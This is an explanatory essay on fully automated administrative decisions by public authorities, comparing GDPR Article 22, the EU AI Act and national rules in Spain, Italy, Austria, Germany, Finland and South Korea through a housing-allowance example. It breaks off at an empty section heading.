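# State decisions made by AI without a human: legal transparency, verification by officials, and other safeguards

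## What it means for the state to decide without a human

Public authorities make very large numbers of decisions about individual people when they assess taxes, award and withdraw benefits, issue permits and impose fines. For most of the history of the modern state, an official read each file and signed the result. Software now does part of this work in many countries. In some procedures it does all of it: it takes in the application, compares it with official registers, works out the outcome and sends the letter. A fully automated decision is one that has legal effect on a person and that a system issues without any official examining the individual case.

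States vary widely in how much they automate administrative decisions. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* compares national legal systems and places China, the United States and Estonia among the most automated administrations, while it finds that Germany and Austria use AI almost exclusively as a technical aid. Italy's Law No 132/2025 directs public authorities to use AI to work faster and better, provided that people can understand how it operates and trace its use. Traceability here means that records can be used to reconstruct which data, rules and system version produced a decision.

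Lawyers developed administrative law around an official who reads the file, gives reasons and answers for the outcome. When software replaces the official, it is no longer obvious who made the decision or who can check it. Some people conclude that an official must make every decision. Others would let machines decide where the law leaves no choice, accept safeguards in place of an official, or check the system as a whole rather than individual cases. All of them rely on the same few legal and technical concepts.

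### What an administrative decision is

An administrative decision is a ruling in which a public authority applies the law to a particular case, establishing or changing someone's legal position. For example, parliament enacts a general rule that poor tenants get help with the rent, and an authority then decides that a particular tenant gets €300 a month from March.

A state decision made without a human needs a legal basis. Unlike a private person, who may do anything the law does not forbid, an authority may act only where the law gives it the power. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, treat this principle of legality as the first test for any automated system, and say that predictive policing without a clear statutory mandate may fail it. The decision also needs a competent official, someone the law empowers to take, change or annul that kind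 of decision. Citizens then know where to complain, courts know whose reasoning to examine, and parliament knows whom to question. Kastanas and Pavlidis recall that when an algorithm downgraded the A-level results of thousands of British school-leavers in 2020, the public could not tell whether the government, the exam regulator or the developers were accountable.

A bank that refuses a loan can also upset someone's life, but the customer can try another bank, whereas nobody can choose another tax office. In many countries, the authority can also enforce its own ruling without going to court first, for instance by taking money out of wages or later benefit payments. A decision that nobody challenges within the deadline, often about a month, normally becomes binding even if it was wrong. This probably matters most for automation, because a programming error can produce thousands of letters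 whose recipients never object. Kastanas and Pavlidis argue more generally that the state must meet a higher standard of justification than a firm because it has a monopoly on coercion.

### A housing allowance as an example

Suppose a city pays a housing allowance to tenants whose household income is no more than €2,000 a month. A hardship clause in the law allows the city to pay households above the limit if a refusal would cause "undue hardship". One applicant has a recorded income of €2,060 and spends a good part of it on care for a disabled child.

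Applying the income limit is a bound decision, in which the law fixes the outcome once the facts are established. Under this rule, the tenant has a right to the money if her income is €1,990 but not if it is €2,060. Applying the hardship clause is a discretionary decision, in which the law leaves the authority a choice of outcome or a margin of assessment. Two conscientious officials could read the same file and disagree, and a court would usually ask only whether each had stayed within the limits of the clause.

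Even bound decisions can require judgement, because somebody has to establish the facts first. An official may have to decide whether a one-off overtime payment counts as monthly income, or whether a grown-up son who sleeps there at weekends belongs to the household. In an automated procedure, the designers settle such points in advance, for everyone. Ferrari Zumbini therefore argues that the old division between bound and discretionary acts no longer fits, since authorities now exercise much of their discretion when they design the algorithm. She would sort decisions into human, automated and hybrid ones instead. She seems right about where the choices are now made, but a court can still use the older division to tell whether the law allows one correct answer or several. Her categories cannot show this, because it does not depend on who or what produced the answer.

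Systems also differ in their technology. A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote in advance, such as "refuse if income exceeds 2,000". A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data; the city might train one on ten years of hardship rulings to predict what an official would have done with a new file. Large language models, which produce text and can read a whole application, are also learned systems. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides the field more finely, into hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic systems. It separates categories only where a technical difference changes what people can do, for example whether an auditor can inspect the logic or a citizen can contest the result.

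Rule-based systems can also cause harm. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of intersecting rules can be too complex for anyone to follow, and that even a readable rule can discriminate. For example, a rule that declines a benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment may exclude women on maternity leave. They also reviewed recent, highly cited research on AI in government and found that 31% of the papers used one type of system to motivate the work but studied another, while 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support. Much of the argument about "AI in government" therefore applies evidence from one type of system to another without checking that it transfers.

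The role a system plays is separate from how it works. In decision support, software informs an official, who then decides, while in full automation no official looks at the case. Rystrøm and colleagues cite earlier classifications that distinguish AI that suggests, AI that offloads work and AI that supersedes human judgement. The city could let a program refuse the €2,060 application outright, have it draft a refusal for an official to sign, or have it attach a hardship score to the file. Only the first arrangement is formally fully automated, but the other two can come very close in practice if the official signs whatever appears on the screen.

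### Whether a machine's output is a decision at all

The Full Court of Australia's Federal Court faced this question in 2018, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. A tax officer entered details into a computer template to generate a letter, which the office sent him. It said that a lump sum of about A$839,000 would clear both if he paid by a certain date. He paid, but the office later said that nobody had decided to waive the interest and demanded more.

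The judges sided with the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and an outward act that expresses the conclusion. The letter was an outward act, but no officer had reached the conclusion it appeared to express. Justice Kerr dissented, reasoning that automated decisions had become common and that the legal idea of a decision had to change as administration changed.

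The case concerned a template letter and human confusion, so it is weak authority on systems that the state has deliberately set up to make decisions. But its reasoning applies beyond those facts. If an output produced without a mental process is not a decision, a citizen may be unable to hold the state to a favourable output, and may also be unable to challenge an unfavourable one under a judicial review statute that covers "decisions". Parliament can solve this by legislating that such outputs count as decisions. Australia's Migration Act does so by treating certain outputs of an approved computer program as decisions of the minister.

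Spain regulates automated decisions by statute across its whole administration. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 defines an automated administrative act as one that a public administration carries out entirely by electronic means, within an administrative procedure, with no public employee intervening directly. The act belongs to the authority because the authority runs the procedure, and no mental process is required. Before automating, the administration must designate the bodies responsible for specifying, programming, maintaining and supervising the system and for controlling its quality, as well as the body that answers for the act on appeal. According to Ferrari Zumbini, a 2021 royal decree also requires authorities to publish their automated acts with a description of the mechanism, the data and the logic behind them.

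Under the Spanish rule, the tenant who was refused an allowance knows whom to appeal against, which *Pintarich* leaves uncertain. But the rule does not ensure that an official has looked at her case. Attribution settles who is responsible for a decision, and a named body can be responsible for a decision that nobody in it has checked.

### Legal transparency and its four parts

Legal transparency consists of the duties to give notice, state reasons, allow access to the case file and make the decision reviewable. People often use "transparency" to mean publishing source code, which is at most a small part of these duties.

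Notice means the tenant learns that a decision exists, what it orders and that a machine took part in it. Without notice, she cannot use any of her other rights and may miss the deadline for an appeal. French law is unusually detailed on this point. According to Kastanas and Pavlidis, the administration must tell people how far and in what way an algorithm contributed to a decision, which data it processed and where they came from, which parameters it applied and what operations it carried out. This duty applies even when the algorithm only assists the person who decides.

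Reasons connect the outcome to the law and the facts. "Your income of €2,060 exceeds the limit" is a reason, and so is an explanation of why the cost of the child's care does not amount to undue hardship. Reasons help the tenant judge whether an appeal is worthwhile, and having to write them down also disciplines whoever decides. Kastanas and Pavlidis worry that officials will come to justify decisions by little more than pointing to the system's output, which would satisfy the duty to give reasons formally without serving its purpose.

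Access to the file lets a person check the information on which the reasons are based. The tenant may accept that the limit is €2,000 but discover in the file that the register counted an overtime payment twice. For automated decisions, the file must also include information about the system. In the *Aerius* cases of 2017 and 2018, which concerned a Dutch system for automated decisions, the Council of State held that authorities must actively disclose the choices behind such a system in good time. France has classed the source code of administrative algorithms as an administrative document since 2016. But Ferrari Zumbini warns that complete technical documentation can overwhelm the reader, and that people need a focused account they can understand.

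Reviewability means that someone other than the original decision-maker, usually a higher authority and then a court, can examine the decision and set it aside. The other three duties mostly serve this one. A legal right does not guarantee reviewability in practice. China's 2021 data protection law gives people a right to reject purely automated decisions by authorities, but Ferrari Zumbini found no case in which a citizen had obtained information in court about an algorithm that a public authority used.

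### Article 22 of the GDPR

The European Union's best-known rule on automated decisions is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to both banks and benefit offices since May 2018. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from basing an assessment of human behaviour on automated processing, and to an EU directive of 1995 that turned this into a general right.

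Article 22(1) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ..." if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate a person or predict things about them. The refusal of a social benefit is a standard example of a legal effect. The article protects only natural persons, so a company cannot invoke it when an automated decision takes away its permit. It also covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. Under the 2017 guidelines of Europe's data protection authorities, a decision still counts as solely automated unless the human involvement is meaningful and not "a token review". The authorities also read the right as a prohibition, so a public body can break the rule even if the person never objects.

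Article 22(2) permits solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. For public authorities, the second ground is nearly the only relevant one, because people do not have contracts with the tax office and consent means little when the authority controls the benefit.

The safeguards depend on the legal ground for automating the decision. In contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) guarantees the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, Article 22(2)(b) requires that law to lay down "suitable measures" to protect the person, but does not list them. A legislature could read this as permission to omit human intervention. Article 22(4) also allows automated decisions to use sensitive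 data, such as health data, only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. The care costs in the hardship application would probably reveal information about a child's health, so the city would have to take this restriction into account.

The EU's Court of Justice addressed several of these points in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave her a poor score. She asked the bureau how it had calculated the score, but it gave her only general information. It argued that it merely computed a probability and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that there would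 otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the bureau would not have to. They also confirmed that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, and held that the "suitable measures" in a law authorising such decisions must include at least human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a way to challenge the result.

An official's signature may therefore not be enough to make a state decision a human one. If an outside agency scores the hardship applications and the city's officials follow the score in nearly every case, the score probably counts as the decision. SCHUFA concerned two separate organisations, so the Court did not have to say what happens when one authority both computes the score and acts on it. The test of meaningful involvement should lead to much the same result in that situation.

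In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The draft removes the opening right and instead permits solely automated decisions where one of the three grounds applies. The contract ground would apply even where a human could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission is abandoning a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, expects that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. These objections apply most to private firms, which rely on contracts. A benefits office would still need a law with suitable safeguards, so little would change for it, except that the article would start from a presumption more favourable to automation.

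None of this is law yet. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the first compromise text among the member states appears to have dropped the change to the structure of Article 22. The governments then agreed on their joint negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) lists personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting among the position's main points and does not mention Article 22. The EU institutions can start negotiating only once the European Parliament has its own position, and it had paused its talks because of a split in its largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a page from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. The original wording of Article 22 therefore still applies as of early December 2026. The United Kingdom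 has already changed its version of the GDPR, which since 5 February 2026 has permitted significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data.

### The AI Act's risk classes and timetable

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 regulates the systems themselves. It sorts them into four risk classes: unacceptable (prohibited), high (subject to the heaviest duties), limited, and minimal. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, many of them state tasks: access to essential public services and benefits, education, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice. The duties for high-risk systems include documentation, human oversight (Article 14) and, for public bodies, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before first use. Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation.

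A system is not high-risk merely because the state uses it. Tax assessment is one of the most heavily automated state activities, yet it is not on the list. Kastanas and Pavlidis point out that a listed system can leave the high-risk class if its actual use poses little danger, but an unlisted system does not enter the class however severe its effects. The Act's recitals also exclude software that only executes rules defined solely by people. In the city's case, the machine-learning system that predicts hardship would be high-risk, while the simple income check would probably fall outside the Act, although its errors could harm a tenant just as much. More complex rule-based software can still count as AI, since the 2026 amendments expressly provide a category for expert systems.

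Those amendments are the part of the November 2025 package that has become law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The recitals justify the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready on time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026, confirms that the standards were late, recording two missed deadlines and a single published standard for high-risk systems.

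A system already in service before December 2027 normally comes under the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city that introduces its hardship predictor in the autumn of 2027 and doesn't change the design could run it for almost three years before those duties apply. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to the city throughout, because the AI Act does not change data protection law.

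## The view that a human official must take every decision

On the strictest view, software may gather documents, do the calculations and draft the letter, but a competent official must make the decision. Supporters of this view want someone in the responsible authority to examine the case and answer for the result. They do not think it is enough for the law to attribute an automated act to a named authority, as Spanish law does.

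Few scholars argue that a human official must take every decision. Probably the best-known theory of this kind is that of Juli Ponce Solé, a law professor in Barcelona. In *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial* (2024), he reserves only discretionary decisions for humans. Italian and Austrian laws come closest to the full claim. The broad and narrow versions rest on much the same arguments. One way to sort these arguments is by whether they would still apply to a machine that decided exactly as well as the best official.

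### Four arguments for a human decision-maker

Public power belongs to offices, which by law are held by people whom parliament can question and superiors can discipline. Ponce Solé compares this with the Spanish rule that only career civil servants may exercise certain public powers. Their protected status helps them stay impartial and resist pressure from politicians and private lobbies, so it matters who decides as well as what they decide. Similarly, under EU case law, an institution may hand over clearly defined executive powers that it can review strictly against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion. Ponce Solé (2025) reports in *El derecho a una buena administración, la automatización, los sistemas algorítmicos* that the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, warned in 2024 that using a powerful AI system may amount to handing over such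 discretion.

Under this reasoning, even the perfect machine could not lawfully decide hardship cases, though it could apply an income limit. But the argument rests on existing law. A parliament can pass a statute that permits automated decisions, and then only a constitutional rule could prevent them.

A more fundamental argument, based on human dignity, is that when the state judges someone's circumstances, it owes her a decision-maker who can understand them. Vaquer Caballería (2023), in *El humanismo del Derecho administrativo de nuestro tiempo*, treats dignity as a foundation of administrative law and points out that it is the subject of the first article of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Ponce Solé writes that machines cannot put themselves in a human being's place because they do not fall ill, grow old or die. The European Ombudsman has likewise said that good administration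 implies "being humane and human".

Dignity is the clearest objection in principle to automated decisions, because it concerns how the state treats a person rather than what she receives, and so applies even to a machine that makes no mistakes. But the objection is hard to apply to every decision. A person suffers little indignity when a computer checks €1,990 against a €2,000 limit and pays her allowance, and an official who clears a hardship file in one minute has not understood the applicant's life either.

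Ponce Solé relies most on a separate claim, that empathy also matters for getting decisions right. Good administration requires the decision-maker to consider every relevant factor, and a person's poverty, disability or honest mistake is often relevant. Under Spain's Civil Code, those who apply rules must also weigh equity, meaning fairness in the individual case. In his view, empathy lets officials see a case from several perspectives and so weigh all the factors, without making them partial. He cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's finding that sound decisions need emotion as well as reason. He worries more that machines will imitate empathy than that they lack it. He recalls Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the first chatbot, Eliza, in 1966 and found that people, including his secretary, came to trust it. Ten years later Weizenbaum warned against giving machines work that needs real empathy,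 such as that of a judge or a police officer.

If empathy is valuable because it produces better decisions, however, a machine that reached those decisions without it would be acceptable. Ponce Solé limits his claim to current technology, and he mentions a suggestion by Damasio and a colleague that machines with a sense of their own vulnerability might one day develop feelings. Orlando (2025), in *Reseña del libro “El Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial de la Unión Europea*, a review of Ponce Solé's later book, also describes the argument as contingent. His example is an algorithm that refuses social assistance on a formal criterion and ignores a medical emergency. This is a bad decision, but a system that took the emergency into account would avoid the criticism.

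The remaining argument is about responsibility. An official can apologise, lose her post or lie awake over a mistake, and software can do none of these things. Ponce Solé cites another legal scholar, McCann, who argues that exercising discretion should involve a moral commitment, and that officials who can hide behind a machine's decision will be tempted to do so. This is a prediction about behaviour, so better institutions might reduce that temptation. The claim that a machine cannot bear responsibility holds in principle, but it doesn't follow that a machine cannot decide. Ferrari Zumbini finds that legal systems have extended the authority's responsibility to cover how it chooses, configures and monitors an algorithm, so there is still somebody to hold to account. Excluding the perfect machine also requires the premise that a person must answer for each decision as her own, which is the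 premise people disagree about.

### The reserve of humanity

In 2019, Ponce Solé brought the phrase "reserve of humanity" into the Spanish debate about AI. It means humans decide, through law, to keep AI out of certain tasks because using it there would be incompatible with the rule of law. He would use it to rule out fully automating discretionary decisions.

He treats discretion as a duty of care. The official must obtain the necessary information, give each relevant factor its due weight, leave out the irrelevant ones and explain the outcome. Spanish lawyers have traditionally described discretion instead as a free choice between options to which the law is indifferent. He then argues that neither of the two main kinds of AI can fulfil this duty.

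Rule-based systems fail because they fix the answer before anyone has seen the case. English lawyers call this fettering a discretion. An authority may have a policy, but according to the judgment in *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* it must not "shut [its] ears" to an application. Ponce Solé finds a Spanish parallel in a Supreme Court ruling of October 2015 on medicine prices. A statute had given the administration discretion over certain price revisions, and a government decree reduced them to a calculation with a single parameter. The court annulled that part of the decree.

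Learned systems do not have this defect, or not in the same form, so he argues instead that they lack empathy, often cannot give the reasons that the law demands, and cannot perform abduction. Abduction means guessing the explanation that best fits incomplete facts. This last objection is out of date. He was describing the technology of 2023 and expected no change in the short or medium term, but language models can now read a file and suggest, for instance, that an applicant's income is €60 over the limit because of one month's overtime. Testing, rather than a general theory of what machines can infer, will show how reliably they do this.

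Ponce Solé also argues from the right to be heard. Article 41 of the EU Charter entitles people to a hearing before an authority takes a measure against them, and he holds that a human has to consider what they say. If the law requires a hearing, even a bound decision, which leaves no discretion, cannot be fully automatic. He therefore criticises the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who do not need a visa. Its regulation provides for reasons and an appeal after a refusal, but not for a hearing before it.

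Otherwise the reserve is fairly modest. It allows software to take decisions in which the law leaves no discretion, and it lets AI support officials in any decision. A legislature may also lift the reserve by express statute if it can show that good administration will be preserved. Some Spanish rules already work this way. A Catalan law of 2010 allows automation only for acts that can be decided by objective criteria, and the government's non-binding Charter of Digital Rights of 2021 reserves discretionary decisions to people unless legislation allows otherwise and provides adequate guarantees.

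The Spanish administrative lawyers Gamero and Huergo, whom Ponce Solé cites as opponents, see no barrier to automating discretionary decisions. Gamero argues that discretion exists so that an authority can adapt to circumstances, and that a well-designed system may sometimes be the best way to do this. Huergo thinks statistical AI makes sense precisely where the authority has some latitude. Gamero's point is persuasive for decisions that recur in large numbers with the same few variables, but less so for a hardship clause, which legislators write for situations they could not foresee. Pedraza Córdoba's *Reserva de humanidad y administraciones públicas* takes a middle position and treats reserving decisions for humans as only one way of dividing work between humans and machines. Other ways include having a human weigh the system's recommendation or hear an appeal.

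### How Italy and Austria require a human

Italian judges considered this view before parliament did. Carloni (2020) explains in *I principi della legalità algoritmica* that the country's code on digital administration assumed human officials would remain responsible for decisions, and neither authorised nor regulated automated ones. The education ministry then used algorithms to assign teachers to posts, and teachers challenged this in court. One objection, which Nicotra and Varone (2019) quote, was that a wholly impersonal computer mechanism cannot assess individual cases as a traditional procedure does.

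The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, nevertheless accepted automated decisions in judgment 2270/2019 of 8 April 2019. It attached three principles to them in judgment 8472/2019 of 13 December 2019 and confirmed these in judgment 881/2020 of 4 February 2020. AteneoWeb's *Algoritmi in ambito amministrativo* summarises them:

- **Knowability:** people have a right to know that an automated process concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic.
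- **Non-exclusivity:** as under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similar effects on them.
- **Non-discrimination:** whoever runs the system should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures for profiling.

Non-exclusivity is less demanding than the strict view, because the court required only a human contribution able to check, confirm or refute the result. The court also praised automation in the same judgments, and in 881/2020 found it particularly useful for standardised procedures with many applications, verifiable data and no discretion. According to Benelli's *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza* (2025), a more recent judgment, 4857/2025, distinguishes algorithmic decisions from algorithms that only support a human decision. This distinction would have little point if algorithmic decisions were unlawful.

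Law 132/2025 is stricter. Article 3 (*Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) requires respect for human autonomy and decision-making power, as well as human oversight and intervention. Article 14 applies this to public authorities, which may use AI only as a supporting tool, and the person who decides "remains solely responsible" for the measure. Ferrari Zumbini infers that an official must be able to examine every output before it becomes final and be free to override it. The law similarly leaves medical decisions to the doctor in every case.

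Two other provisions in the Gazzetta Ufficiale text weaken this. The law takes its definition of AI from the EU's AI Act, so the simple rule-based software that public offices often use probably falls outside Article 14. Article 3 also provides that the law creates no duties for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act, which does not require an official to take every decision. An authority with a fully automated learned system could try to rely on Article 3. The specific wording of Article 14 seems the better guide to what parliament wanted, but the courts will have to reconcile the two articles.

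Austria's rule is older and does not depend on any definition of AI. Under Article 18 of its General Administrative Procedure Act, an authorised person must approve and sign written decisions. Ferrari Zumbini concludes that an official must ultimately certify even a decision that AI generated, though she calls the signature "merely formal", a way of showing that somebody is responsible. Federal tax law, a field where offices issue decisions in bulk, suspends this requirement by treating automated decisions as approved if the authority's own systems produced them. Germany generally permits full automation only where the law leaves the authority no choice, and at least one regional constitution, Bremen's, makes a broader statement in Article 12, which places human beings above technology and machines.

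### The housing allowance under this view

An Austrian-style rule would make an official approve the allowance even for the tenant with €1,990, although the law leaves nothing to choose. The official could still usefully check the facts. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, discusses a hypothetical, based on a Dutch case, in which a restaurant owner applies for a pandemic bonus on an online platform. The platform rejects her as ineligible without giving a reason or letting her correct anything, and nobody hears her before or afterwards. She may have made a clerical mistake, but she cannot find out. An official who talked to her might have cleared it up quickly. The example supports human contact when an application fails or the facts are in doubt, but it gives little reason to make an official countersign a correct payment.

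The case for a human decision is much stronger for the tenant with €2,060, because an official can read about the care costs, ask whether they will last and consider what a refusal would do to the household. Software could still help by collecting receipts or finding comparable cases. But the city would be fettering its discretion if it programmed the software to find hardship whenever care costs exceed 20% of income and allowed no exceptions.

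The two halves of the example are also hard to separate. Suppose the city automates only the income check, and the program sends a refusal to everyone above €2,000. Each refusal implies that the hardship clause does not help the recipient, although nobody has considered the clause. The income check then settles the discretionary question too, without anyone noticing. A reserve limited to discretionary decisions must therefore cover every refusal above the limit, or at least every one where the file contains some sign of hardship.

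### Empty signatures and human error

The most obvious objection is that an official's signature is weak evidence that she checked the decision. An official who has to approve 400 letters in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and experiments on how officials use AI advice give more reason to doubt that involving her guarantees a real check. Her involvement may even make things worse, because the letter looks like a human decision and she takes the blame for a result she could not examine.

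Defenders reply that officials who sign without a real review are breaking the rule, which does not show that the rule is wrong. Both the GDPR's test of meaningful involvement and Ferrari Zumbini's reading of the Italian law require someone who can change the outcome. Ponce Solé cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer warning of an American missile launch to be false and did not act on it. His case shows what a human can contribute, but he had to assess one alarm rather than 400 letters. The defenders' reply succeeds only if the state pays for enough officials with enough time, and a government that automates to save staff is unlikely to do that for every decision. Reserving only some decisions for humans is more plausible, since the same officials could then concentrate on the cases that need them.

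The other objection is that officials are slow, inconsistent and biased. Ponce Solé concedes most of this. People tire, have limited memory, and show what psychologists call noise, or unwanted differences between decisions in similar cases. The Council of State made the same point in judgment 8472/2019. In a passage Ponce Solé translates, it says that algorithms could correct the distortions of human thinking, but that this gives their decisions an "aura" of neutrality. He answers that machines pick up biases from their data and their programmers, and that their errors can harm far more people than one bad official can. He would let AI help officials decide more consistently, but not replace them.

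These answers apply to flawed systems, but would not apply to one that testing had shown to be fairer than the office it replaced. They also don't address delay, and a tenant who waits four months for a considered human decision may have lost the flat by then. Defenders can still argue that some inconsistency in hardship cases is acceptable for the sake of individual judgement. They can't argue this about the income limit, because if two decisions on the same facts differ, one of them is wrong.

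## The view that machines may decide alone where the law leaves no choice

On a middle view, software may decide alone if the law fixes the outcome once the facts are known, but an official must decide if the law leaves the authority a choice. Germany, Finland and South Korea have each put a version of this rule in their general administrative procedure law. Ponce Solé's reserve of humanity leads to nearly the same division, though he starts from the decisions that humans must keep.

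### What an official could add

When parliament sets an income limit of €2,000, officials in the housing office have no power to change it. An official who refuses a tenant with an income of €1,990 because she seems comfortable enough is breaking the law. Officials can do no better than apply the rule correctly, and a program that compares two numbers will do that every time.

Her involvement also takes time. If 100,000 tenants apply each year and an official spends five minutes on each file, the checks take more than 8,300 hours, or about a year's work for five people. Those five people could be hearing hardship cases instead. In *Germany*, a chapter on that country's law, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) describe the hope that automation will free officials for atypical cases and for work that needs judgement and empathy.

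Bound decisions are also easier for courts to review, because a judge can redo the calculation and replace a wrong answer with the right one. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report one interpretation that the German legislature limited full automation to matters that computers can handle easily and courts can review in full.

Some decisions of this kind are already familiar. German legal scholars hold that a traffic light issues administrative acts because it orders drivers to stop, though no official forms an intention each time it turns red. There is also no such intention when a permit counts as granted because the authority let a deadline pass. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer use the permit example against scholars who, much like the majority in *Pintarich*, think that an administrative act needs a human declaration of will. They also mention motorway speed limits that algorithms set in real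 time, but these fit the middle view less well, because no statute fixes whether the limit in light rain should be 100 or 120.

### Section 35a, condition by condition

Germany has allowed fully automated administrative acts under its general procedural law since section 35a was introduced on 1 January 2017 (Ludwigs and Velling). The section came with a reform of tax procedure. Its single sentence, as given in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets automatic equipment issue an administrative act by itself if a legal provision permits this and there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

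The first condition, a legal provision, means that a city cannot fully automate decisions on its allowance until legislation permits this for that type of decision, even if its IT department is ready. As Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer summarise its report, the parliamentary committee intended section 35a partly as a warning to lawmakers, and left the choice of suitable procedures to them rather than to the administration. Lawmakers have used this power sparingly, for example for vehicle registration and the broadcasting fee, a flat charge for each home. The rule for the fee, in Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets the regional broadcasters fully automate their notices but repeats the two other conditions of section 35a.

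The second condition is that the authority has no discretion. Discretion here means a choice of outcome, which German statutes usually signal with the word "may". If the city "may" pay a household above the limit, a program cannot decide whether it does. Two cases are less clear. In the first, the circumstances leave only one lawful outcome, which lawyers call a discretion reduced to zero. In the second, the authority has bound itself through internal guidelines on how it will use its discretion. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that automation may be lawful in the first case and call the second borderline. Automation seems risky in both, because somebody must look at a case to know that it allows only one outcome, and an authority could get around the condition by writing itself a guideline and then automating it.

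The third condition is that the authority has no margin of assessment. Such a margin concerns the requirements for a decision rather than its outcome. It exists where the statute uses a term whose application the courts leave partly to the authority, as they do with the marking of an oral examination. Scholars would also exclude planning decisions, which require a balancing of interests, and procedures in which third parties or other authorities must take part, though the section does not list these exclusions explicitly.

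An automated act that breaches section 35a because no provision authorises it is unlawful but normally not void, so it becomes binding if nobody challenges it in time. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer add that scholars see the breach as a procedural error, which a court may disregard under section 46 of the Act if it obviously did not affect the result. In a bound decision the law fixes the result, so a tenant whose income really is too high would probably gain nothing by proving that no law authorised the machine to decide. If a machine has made a discretionary decision, however, that decision is also flawed in substance and may be void.

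### Facts that the program does not ask for

An automated income check can calculate correctly and still start from the wrong income. German authorities have a duty to investigate the facts themselves, but a program checks only what its designers thought of. When the legislature introduced section 35a, it therefore added a sentence to section 24. The sentence requires an authority that uses automatic equipment to issue administrative acts to take into account facts that a party reports, if they matter in the individual case and the automatic procedure would not have found them. A bill in the papers of the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg copies this sentence and section 35a into that state's law.

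The city's online form would need a box where the tenant can write that the register counted her overtime twice, and the city would need a way to act on what she writes. The general Act does not specify how this should work, whereas a German tax return has a field for sending the case to an official. The duty also helps only people who know what to report. Under an exception from 1976, an authority that issues acts with automatic equipment may skip the otherwise required hearing, so the tenant may not be asked anything. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think the exception needs revising now that technology makes hearings easier.

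Ferrari Zumbini reads section 24 as bringing a human element back into the automated procedure. That was a natural reading in 2017, when only a person could understand a paragraph of free text. But the sentence places the duty on the authority, not on an official, and covers only facts that the automatic procedure would miss. A language model can now read the tenant's note and pick out the overtime. If the city added one to its system, it could argue that the procedure had found the fact itself, and the human element would disappear without any change in the law.

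### The Finnish and South Korean rules

Finland added a chapter on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act, effective 1 May 2023. A system may complete a decision if the case involves nothing that requires individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed the elements that do. The authority must assess in advance whether a case involves such elements. If the city were in Finland, an official could decide that the care costs amount to undue hardship and leave the calculation and the letter to the software.

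The system must follow processing rules that people have drawn up in advance on the basis of the law. This excludes decisions by machine-learning systems, because nobody wrote the rules they apply. The requirement goes further than a French ruling of 2018, which was against relying solely on algorithms that revise their own rules without human control. The person must also be told that the decision was automated. She must be able to ask the authority, free of charge, to correct it, and a human must decide that request. This right to request a correction is not required if the authority has granted what she asked for and no one else is a party.

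Article 20 of South Korea's General Act on Public Administration, enacted in 2021, is closer to section 35a. An authority may use a fully automated system to make a decision if a statute allows it, but not if the decision is discretionary. Unlike the German provision, Article 20 expressly includes systems that use AI. South Korea's legislature could therefore let a machine-learning system assess whether applicants meet a statutory requirement, as long as the law dictated the decision that followed from that assessment.

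In Germany and South Korea, whether a decision may be automated depends on what power the statute gives the authority, which a lawyer can usually tell from the wording. In Finland it depends on what the case requires, a test that is nearer to the real concern but leaves more to the authority that wants to automate. German welfare law, which has its own procedural code, comes close to the Finnish test. It permits full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions. A German housing allowance would fall under this code, and the tenant's care costs would be a good reason to send her file to an official, provided that somebody had designed the system to detect them.

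### Judgement inside a bound decision

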